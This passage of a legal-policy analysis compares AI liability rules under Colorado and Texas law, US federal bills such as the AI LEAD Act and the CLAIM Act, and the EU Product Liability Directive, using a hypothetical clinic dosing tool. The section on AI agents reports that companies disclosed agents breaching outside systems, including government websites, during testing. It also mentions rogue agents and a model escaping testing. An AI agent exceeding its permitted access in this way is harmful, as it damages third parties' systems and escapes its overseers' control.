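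Colorado's act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk programme and the annual assessments if they used a system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on the developer's impact assessment. They could therefore have earned the presumption of reasonable care with fairly little work. Small developers got no exemption, so a start-up that built a hiring tool on a frontier model would have had the same documentation duties as the largest software companies.

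The Texas defence is cheaper because it covers red-teaming and complaints without requiring a framework. Small firms still have little financial reason to build a full programme. If one employee earning $120,000 a year spent half her time on it, the programme would cost $60,000. That equals five maximum penalties for curable violations, which the firm could avoid by fixing the violations after a notice. A firm that risks an uncurable violation or large damages claims has more financial reason to build a full programme.

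Nobody has published good figures for Colorado's new law. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had not quantified what its draft rules would cost businesses. The attorney general has offered only informal relief, saying he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust.

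Firms deciding how much to spend will also consider how likely the state is to catch them. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, but EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, a commentary from a privacy advocacy group, notes that individuals cannot sue to enforce their rights under the new law. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in the fiscal year it takes effect, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

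## The AI LEAD Act and later federal bills on developer liability

The AI LEAD Act would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer in federal court, and would void contract terms that take that right away. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it as S. 2937 on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) contains no safe harbour. A developer can show a jury that it tested its product, published the results and hired an auditor, but none of these steps defeats a claim.

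### Four grounds for suing a developer

Judges have been divided since *Garcia* over whether an AI system is a product. The bill would settle the question for claims brought under it by defining every AI system as a product. Its definition of an AI system covers both frontier models and simple programs that score loan applications. Its definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, whereas courts applying ordinary product liability law often refuse to compensate purely financial loss.

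A claimant can win by proving that any of these caused the harm:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the product.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The product did not match an express warranty, such as a promise that a dosing tool checks every patient's kidney function.
- The product had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous when someone used it, or misused it in a way the developer could reasonably have foreseen.

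Liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect is strict, so the developer must pay even if it "exercised all possible care".

Someone who claims that the design was defective must usually identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court may also infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. That would help a patient whose expert cannot explain why a model produced a particular dose.

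These rules closely follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law. Leake & Andersson trace part of the bill to a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses. Manufacturers have long wanted claimants to have to prove an alternative design, so the bill is less hostile to developers than its sponsors' speeches suggest.

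The bill leaves unclear which claims that requirement covers. It attaches the requirement to claims of careless design, but describes those claims as alleging that a product is "unreasonably dangerous", which is the test for strict liability. If the requirement applies only to carelessness claims, a patient could avoid it by suing in strict liability over the same flaw. If it applies to both, the strict liability claim is much harder to win than it looks.

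Under the bill, a product that breaks an applicable safety statute counts as defective for the risks the statute addresses. A safe harbour would protect a developer that complied, but under the bill compliance is only something the court "may consider". In a claim over warnings, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The developer need not warn of an obvious risk, but the court presumes that no risk is obvious to a user under 18.

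Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general can sue. Claimants have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and they can recover legal fees if they win. The list does not include companies, even though the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business", so a company that lost money through a faulty AI system would probably have to rely on state law.

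### When a deployer has to pay

The bill treats a deployer as the developer if the deployer makes a "substantial modification" to the product or causes the harm by intentionally using it contrary to its intended use. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the product's function or purpose. A deployer that licenses a system and uses it as intended is not normally liable.

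In the clinic case, the frontier developer sells its model for other companies to build on, so turning it into a dosing tool is not an unauthorised change. The small company is still liable for defects in the tool, because it designed and coded the tool and is therefore its developer. The patient can also sue the frontier developer, but must prove that the model itself was defective.

A frontier developer could try to avoid this liability by forbidding medical use in its usage policy, then arguing that the small company modified or misused the model. The bill excuses a developer from strict liability for harm "solely caused by a substantial modification", and it does not stop a developer from defining the intended use narrowly. But an unenforced ban would not help the developer much. If it knows that hundreds of customers build medical tools, it can reasonably anticipate the modification,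 and it remains strictly liable for defects that cause harm through foreseeable misuse.

The clinic could usually get out of the federal suit early. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer can seek dismissal if the developer is available and solvent. The court must grant the request unless the deployer modified or misused the product. The patient could still bring a malpractice claim under state law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict.

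If the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise beyond reach, the court may hold a deployer such as the clinic liable to the same extent as the developer. If the dosing company had gone bankrupt, the clinic could owe the patient $2 million for a defect it could not have found. The clinic could claim reimbursement and legal fees only from the bankrupt company.

Many states have a similar rule for shops, which are liable for a defective product only if its manufacturer is bankrupt or out of reach. The bill's rule gives a clinic a reason to ask a software supplier for proof of insurance. It suits private individuals less well, yet the bill also counts people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers. Someone who runs a free foreign model at home could be liable in the developer's place if the model injured a neighbour. Foreign developers would have to appoint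 a US agent to receive court papers, but that would not guarantee money to pay a judgment.

The rule for shared fault is badly drafted. It makes a developer and a deployer "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that each caused, although joint and several liability normally covers the whole harm. Suppose the clinic deliberately misused the tool, a jury attributes 75% of the $2 million to the developer and 25% to the clinic, and the developer can pay only $500,000. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the clinic pays the other $1.5 million. If the clinic owes only its own portion, it pays $500,000 and the patient is left $1 million short.

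### The contract terms that Title II would void

The bill's anti-waiver rule, in Title II, limits what a developer may put in a contract with a deployer and what either of them may put in "terms and conditions relevant to a covered product". The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes these as terms with a consumer, but the bill's text doesn't limit them to consumers, so the rule would also cover the standard terms that a software company gives its business customers.

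Both parts of the bill ban language that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for harm from the product. The ban protects claims under both state law and the bill. Courts could not enforce such language, and an attorney general could sue to have it removed.

The word "unreasonably" applies only to limits on liability, so a clause that waived the right to sue or banned class actions would be void however fair the rest of the contract was. To proscribe a forum is to forbid it, so a clause that required every suit to be brought in Delaware would be void because it forbids all other courts, while one that merely allowed suits there would remain valid.

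The rule is clearly aimed at forced arbitration, but the bill never mentions it. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the federal statute in that case voided waivers of consumers' rights, because Congress had not clearly overridden the Federal Arbitration Act. The bill's reference to "any forum or procedure" goes further than that statute, but a developer would certainly cite the case. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming arbitration in the bill. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes another 2026 draft that does this for whistleblowers' rights.

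The ban on waivers also has no exception for settlements. Read literally, it would stop an injured user from giving up her claim in return for payment. She is a deployer, and a settlement is a contract that waives a right. A court would probably limit the ban to terms agreed before the injury.

Two firms could still agree to a reasonable cap on liability, but the bill gives courts no test for what is reasonable. The small company's licence caps the frontier developer's liability at $100,000, or 5% of the patient's loss. A court might accept that cap if lawyers on both sides had negotiated it in exchange for a lower price and the small company could insure against the rest of the loss. It would have less reason to accept the same cap in a standard form contract that the small company could not change. Title II's heading refers to "unconscionable" limitations, and that standard would help developers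 because courts seldom find a contract between businesses unconscionable. A cap of one dollar might still be void because it amounts to a waiver, whatever the licence price.

Indemnity clauses are more likely to remain enforceable, because they leave the patient's claim intact. The small company could argue that a clause requiring it to reimburse the frontier developer limits the developer's liability in substance. The developer would reply that Congress had not mentioned such clauses, whereas Colorado's new law expressly voids some of them.

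The AI LEAD Act would give a deployer that has had to pay damages in a developer's place a right to reimbursement. A contract that required the deployer to bear that cost would waive this right and be void. In other cases, a frontier developer with enough bargaining power could probably still use a contract to pass an injured patient's damages on to a small deployer. The European Union's Product Liability Directive has no reasonableness test, but it too protects the injured person rather than the firms in the supply chain.

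### The case for the bill and the objections

Durbin argues that letting victims sue would force companies "to develop their products with safety in mind", according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, also expects strong product liability law to make companies consider safety throughout the design process. This argument is most convincing for dangers a developer can find and fix at reasonable cost, such as a missing range check. It is less convincing for dangers nobody could have foreseen, where strict liability compensates the victim but gives the developer little guidance.

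According to the bill's findings, it would also give developers and deployers more certainty. That is doubtful, because the bill lets states enact stronger protections, so a developer would face a new federal claim in addition to the law of every state.

Much of the vocabulary that opponents could call vague, such as "manifestly unreasonable", comes from existing product liability law, and courts have applied it for decades to cars and machinery. The objection that the bill is too vague to guide an engineer is stronger against terms with no such history. For example, the bill counts as harm a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It is unclear whether this includes a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to stop seeing friends.

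The bill would apply to every suit filed after it became law, even if the harm had already happened. A developer cannot go back and make a product safer, so liability for past harm does not improve safety. The bill might also revive claims that are too late under state law, since many states allow only two or three years to sue over an injury. Supporters can answer that selling a dangerously defective product was never lawful in the ordinary sense, and that the bill mostly gives victims a more certain way to recover damages they could already seek. This answer does not work for contracts, because a developer that charged a low price in 2024 in return for a cap on its liability could lose the cap and be unable to change the price.

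The bill does not exempt small developers. A student who publishes a free AI tool counts as a developer and faces the same strict liability as a frontier company, and one serious claim could bankrupt a firm with three employees. Supporters can point out that product liability law has never exempted small manufacturers, and that an overdose does the same harm when a small company causes it. The bill does help small firms that only use AI, by letting them leave most suits and challenge one-sided contracts. A firm like the dosing company, which both buys a model and sells a product, gets some of this help but still bears most of the bill's burden.

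The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and, like the RISE Act, will lapse in early January 2027. Durbin did not seek re-election in 2026, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it.

### Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on 18 March 2026. The draft, a nearly 300-page plan for federal AI policy, repeats the AI LEAD Act's main liability rules. According to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private claimants sue developers on the same four grounds. They could also sue deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it.

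The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) describes the same rule as a bar on "unconscionable" limitations. The firms' different wording shows how easily lawyers could disagree about the test. A company that had accepted a low cap would find it much easier to argue that the cap was unreasonable than that it was unconscionable.

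Blackburn's draft would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, whereas the AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230. A developer sued under the AI LEAD Act could therefore still try to invoke Section 230 immunity.

The think tank Foundation for American Innovation attacked the draft in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) as "undermining American technological leadership irreparably". Its leading examples were the draft's copyright rules and nationalisation study. Congress could drop both without changing the liability rules.

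### Two bills about AI agents

By autumn 2026 Congress was more concerned with AI agents that act without a person approving each step. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new incidents that month in which their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded with a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes the senators' argument that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

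On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that Targeted News Service identifies as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that AI agents cause. Trahan's draft concerns victims' claims for damages, while the Hawley–Murphy bill also provides for criminal prosecution.

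Waivers matter less in these cases than in a suit by a chatbot's user. Suppose a retailer's AI purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's network and deletes its orders. The supplier has signed nothing with the developer, and no private contract can prevent a criminal prosecution. The developer and the retailer could still use an indemnity clause to decide which of them ultimately pays the supplier's damages, unless the legislation forbids it. Courts often refuse to enforce an indemnity for a deliberate crime, but an agent's unplanned break-in may not count as one.

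### Pre-emption as a shield without conditions

Pre-emption can protect developers more completely than any safe harbour. If Congress barred state tort claims against AI developers and created no federal claim to replace them, every developer would be immune, including one that had never tested its model. The RISE Act would at least make developers publish documents before its pre-emption clause protected them.

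The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released on 4 June 2026, is much narrower. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan states that the draft does not pre-empt common-law remedies. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that the preserved remedies include "product liability claims".

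The patient in the clinic case could therefore still sue for negligence or over a defective product, but a developer might argue that a particular verdict conflicted with federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car that had no driver's airbag, although the federal car safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability. The Court reasoned that a verdict against Honda would have frustrated a federal regulation that deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices. A frontier developer could make a similar argument if federal rules deliberately let it choose between safety methods, but the argument would be much weaker if the rules imposed only a general duty to manage risks.

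The draft does shield one group, safety auditors, from liability. Large frontier developers would have to hire federally licensed organisations to assess their safety measures, and those organisations would be "immune from claims of loss" from any model they had audited. If a careless auditor approved a dangerous model, the victims could sue the developer but not the auditor, and they could not recover money from the auditor's insurer if the developer ran out of money.

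The draft would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with similar federal duties. Claimants in Illinois could then no longer cite a breach of the state's act as evidence of negligence, though they could try to cite a breach of the federal duties instead.

The draft's effect on state statutes that create liability specifically for AI, such as the product liability bill that Senator Edly-Allen introduced in Illinois, is harder to predict. These statutes are not common law, and they would not clearly come within the draft's protection for laws of general application. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025) explains that this term has no settled meaning in this context but at least excludes laws that single out AI. A state's ordinary product liability statute would be safe because it covers products such as ladders as well as software.

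Whether an AI liability statute survives would depend on whether it regulates how models are developed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts to judge a law by its effect. He thinks they would probably strike down a law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop AI, even if it claimed to regulate deployment. He cites a Supreme Court decision against a California ban on selling certain pig meat. The ban in effect gave orders to slaughterhouses, which the state had no power to regulate.

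A reply, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, argues that Bullock overlooked the word "model". The draft defines a model as a set of learned parameters, not as the products that companies build with it. It also preserves state laws on activities "upon or after the deployment" of a model, including the distribution and use of products that incorporate one. On this reading, most state AI laws would survive.

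The reply is persuasive for products like the dosing tool. The small company can add a range check without retraining the model, so a statute making it liable for the missing check does not regulate model development. The reply is less persuasive for a statute that makes a frontier developer liable for a dangerous ability its model learned in training. The harm would occur after deployment, but the developer might be able to prevent it only by training the model differently. States could answer that a liability statute lets the developer leave the model unchanged if it pays for the harm. That distinguishes the statute from the meat ban, although the Supreme Court has sometimes treated damages awards as regulation. Congress could remove most of the doubt by extending the protection for common-law remedies to remedies under state statutes.

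Safety groups opposed the draft for a broader reason. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from responding to new harms, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee.

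In September, senators were negotiating a different bill, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. If only federal officials could enforce the duty, and the final text overrode tort law as well as state regulation, a careless developer could face federal enforcement without having to compensate the people it harmed.

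### The administration's preference for lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argued in late 2026 that existing liability law could make new AI rules unnecessary, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump added that the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. He also signed a safety accord with AI executives on 29 September, which Lau and colleagues describe as voluntary.

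On 9 October the administration's new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". The statement, which followed Anthropic's disclosure of a breach, did not specify the consequences of failing to comply.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, and Eastland both report that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a network while doing an unrelated task, the prosecutor may find nobody who intended the access. A hacked company that sues over a defective product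 may also fail if it lost only money.

The bills by Hawley and his partners address these gaps, so an administration that wanted to rely on lawsuits in place of regulation would have good reason to support them. Bessent and Sacks instead defended existing law. In March the White House had asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to ArentFox Schiff. Such pre-emption is compatible with relying on lawsuits only if Congress leaves state tort law in place, as the Great American AI Act would.

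Democrats proposed both more liability and more regulation. On the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, four weeks before the midterm elections, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Both were in practice plans for the Congress that meets in January 2027, because so little of the current one was left. Either would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Republican senators had already blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. A liability bill with a Republican sponsor such as Hawley has a better chance, particularly while the administration is telling victims to rely on the courts.

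## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), someone injured by defective software can claim damages from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, and no contract can limit or exclude that claim. The AI LEAD Act's anti-waiver title would protect the same kind of liability in the United States. The EU directive, which replaces one from 1985, has no safe harbour for developers that test their models, publish documents about them or obtain a certificate.

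### The start date and the national laws

Each of the 27 member states must pass a law to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones, until a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A chatbot released in November 2026 can still come under the new rules if an update substantially changes its purpose or risks, because it then counts as a new product from the date of the update.

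The law firm Reed Smith's summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws implementing the directive. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria will almost certainly be late. Its public consultation ended on 12 November, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that parliament had still not received a government bill.

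A patient in a country that has missed the deadline for adopting the directive into national law cannot sue a developer under the directive itself, because it binds states, not private firms. The country's courts will apply the existing national statute and interpret it in line with the directive where its wording allows. If she loses because of the delay, she may have a claim against her government under a principle the EU's Court of Justice established in *Francovich* (1991).

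### Software is a product, but information is not

The directive defines software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, whether customers run them on a device, reach them through the cloud or pay for a subscription. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore not help it under the directive.

Developers have one related argument left, which is that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information, and the preamble states that information is not a product. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The comparison with a newspaper is weak for the dosing tool in the clinic case, which calculates a new number for each patient, but stronger for a chatbot that repeats a false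 statement from a book. The preamble favours the victim in both cases, since it makes a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

Suppose the clinic is in Zagreb, the small company launches its dosing tool there in January 2027, and the patient's losses are €2 million. The small company is a manufacturer under the directive because it developed the tool. A firm that sells someone else's software under its own name is also a manufacturer, and so is a hospital that builds a tool for its own wards.

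The frontier developer supplied a component, so it is liable to the patient if its model was defective and made the tool defective. The small company is liable for the whole tool, including any defect in the model. If both firms are liable, the patient can collect the full €2 million from either.

But the developer has a defence that the small company lacks. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A missing range check is a flaw in the tool's design, so the developer would probably not be liable. The defence would be much harder to use if the developer's model had misread numbers in every customer's product.

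A firm can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it. If product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, that threshold applies. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new danger or increase or change the nature of an existing one. A company that retrains a scheduling assistant to sort emergency calls and then supplies it is liable for damage caused by a defect, unless it proves that the defect lay in a part that the retraining did not affect. The original developer may also remain liable if it authorised the retraining, because the directive treats authorised changes as within the developer's control.

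If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. This is useful against American developers, though software sold directly over the internet may have no separate importer. Distributors are liable only if they fail to name a responsible firm, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked. If every liable firm is insolvent, the patient may recover nothing, because the directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes.

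### What the patient must prove

The patient must prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Unlike many American claimants, she does not have to identify a better design. A warning that the tool sometimes makes mistakes cannot make an otherwise defective tool safe.

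Many European courts give claimants far less access to a company's documents than American courts do. Under the directive, once the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can restrict who sees trade secrets. The judge can also require the company to present technical records in a form the patient can understand, which may mean compiling new documents.

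Reed Smith notes that many member states do not protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers. A European claimant could therefore obtain a red-team report that an American developer might withhold as legal advice.

The court presumes that the tool was defective if the company does not disclose what it should, if the tool did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused her injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

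Another presumption applies when the evidence is too complex. Suppose the tool recommended a dose only slightly above the normal range, and the patient's kidneys were already failing. Her expert thinks the dose probably did the damage but cannot prove it to the usual standard under national law. If the court finds that she faces "excessive difficulties", she needs to show only that the defect was a likely cause. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can then try to disprove the link.

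Finland and Sweden have proposed tests that are easier to meet than "excessive difficulties". These may be unlawful, because the directive generally forbids member states to give claimants more or less protection than it provides.

### No waivers and no statutory caps

Under Article 15, an injured person's claim cannot be "limited or excluded by a contractual provision or by national law". A liability cap in a chatbot's terms of service therefore cannot limit the claim. A member state also could not pass a law like the RISE Act for injuries that the directive covers, even in exchange for strict disclosure duties.

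States can also no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, as the 1985 directive allowed. Germany had set its cap at €85 million. The change could be expensive for an AI developer and its insurer, since one flaw in a widely used model can injure people in thousands of places at once.

The ban applies only "in relation to the injured person", so an indemnity from the small company and the €100,000 cap in its licence could both be enforceable unless national contract law invalidates them.

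### The defences that remain

A manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This could exclude liability for harm from an unreleased model that escapes during testing. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product was released, but not if the defect was caused by software still within its control. This includes defects caused by a bad update or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

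Obeying the law is a defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. A developer that met every requirement of the EU's AI Act but still sold a dangerous tool would have to pay damages.

The defence for undiscoverable defects is harder to apply to AI. The manufacturer must prove that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company gains nothing by not testing its own product. The relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, including any time when it can still send updates. If outside researchers publish a flaw in an AI tool in March and the tool injures a patient in June, the company has probably lost the defence.

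Much will depend on how the court describes the defect. Developers know that language models sometimes invent facts, so they can hardly call that defect undiscoverable. The argument is more plausible for an error that appears only with one rare combination of drugs. The patient would answer that the defect was the missing range check, which any engineer could have noticed.

The directive lets countries depart from this defence within limits. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. The same claim could therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany.

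A doctor's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. In the earlier example, the doctor was 60% at fault, but the patient can still collect the whole €2 million from the small company. The company can seek a contribution from the doctor's insurer under national law. The patient's own carelessness can reduce her award, for example if she ignored a safety update.

An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

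### Which losses the directive covers

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to some kinds of property and data.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A patient's kidney failure | Yes |
| A user's depression, if medically recognised | Yes |
| A freelancer's laptop, used for both work and leisure | Yes |
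| Work files on that laptop | No |
| Money a tenant loses because a chatbot gave her the wrong court deadline | No |
| A job that an applicant loses because an AI system discriminated against her | No |
| A retailer's lost sales after an AI agent fails | No |

For the losses in the last four rows, the victim must claim under other law, and the defendant can rely on any limit that law allows. A retailer that accepted a low cap on its supplier's liability is probably bound by it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives a banking example in which JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not change that arrangement, because it covers harm to people and not money lost in a bad transaction.

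### Open-source software and small suppliers

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model for anyone to use, change and share is exempt. She loses the exemption if she charges for the model, or supplies it in return for personal data that she uses for anything beyond improving its security or compatibility.

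A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is harder to classify, because supply can be commercial under the directive even when it is free. If the licence forbids some uses, the model may not count as open-source software under the directive.

Despite the exemption, the patient still has someone to sue if a business builds the volunteer's model into a product. The dosing company would be liable for the model's defects as if it had written the model itself, and it would have to pay all the damages.

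A manufacturer that builds a small supplier's software into its product may agree by contract not to recover damages from that supplier. The supplier must be a micro or small enterprise when it first markets the component, which broadly means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. The staff and finances of linked companies count towards those limits, so a frontier developer could not qualify by selling through a small subsidiary.

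Suppose an eight-person firm sells a large device maker a module that reads laboratory results, and the device maker agrees to such a waiver. If the module misreads a result and a patient loses €2 million, the waiver does not reduce her claim. But if the device maker pays her, it cannot recover the money from the small firm.

The patient can still sue the small firm directly, because the waiver does not bind her. The firm would be wise to ask the device maker for an indemnity as well.

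The rule does not help the dosing company, because it is a small firm buying from a very large one. A frontier developer might even demand the same waiver from it. The dosing company could argue that the directive, by expressly permitting such waivers for small suppliers, implies that large ones may not have them. The developer would reply that the directive leaves claims between firms to national law, which usually lets businesses agree to whatever terms they like.

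### The withdrawn AI liability proposal

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped businesses as well as individuals and covered losses that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and would have presumed causation under certain conditions.

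If a recruitment system rejected an applicant because of her age, the proposal would still have required her to prove that someone had broken a duty meant to protect her, for example by failing to check the training data. The court could then have presumed that this failure produced the biased result, provided the link was reasonably likely. Without the proposal, she depends on national fault law and existing EU equality law. Equality law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the facts suggest discrimination, but it helps her less in suing the developer.

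The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive because it foresaw no agreement, and published the formal notice that October. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed "big reluctance" among national governments. Parliament was also divided, and its internal market committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

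Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have fragmented the rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument had some merit, because the proposal would have let states keep rules more favourable to claimants. But withdrawing it left fault claims to 27 national systems with no common minimum. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* describes a July 2025 study that found both the proposal and the Product Liability Directive inadequate for high-risk AI and recommended strict liability instead.

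### Objections from industry and the replies

Technology companies had pressed for simpler rules, and some in the industry welcomed the withdrawal as a way to "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. In an October 2026 debate, the Swedish centre-right legislator Arba Kokalari told the European Parliament that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, replied that if a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

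Her comparison is a fairer criticism of the AI Act than of the product directive, which will soon cover injuries caused by AI under the same rule as injuries caused by phone chargers. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, was more precise, telling Tech Policy Press that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. The dispute is now mostly about losses that the product directive doesn't cover, including those of companies hacked by AI agents. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers development and testing.

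Januschewsky, who is about to launch an app he built with an AI coding tool, argues that the product directive matters more than the AI Act to small software firms. Such a firm cannot cap an injured user's claim in its terms of service, so it may have to buy insurance or risk bankruptcy. Defenders of the directive can answer with his own comparison to kettle makers, who already face this liability. A small kettle maker has to insure itself too, although a kettle can be tested more thoroughly than a language model.

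Manufacturers can also object that the presumptions come close to making them prove their innocence. The European Parliament and Council answer in the preamble that manufacturers have expert knowledge that injured people lack, and that claimants must still show that a defect or its causal role is likely. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, lists the directive among its success stories in *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*. Nobody yet knows how often courts will use the presumptions or what insurers will charge for the risk. By 9 December 2030, the Commission must report on the directive's costs, its benefits and the availability of insurance.

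## Model bills that impose liability only on frontier developers

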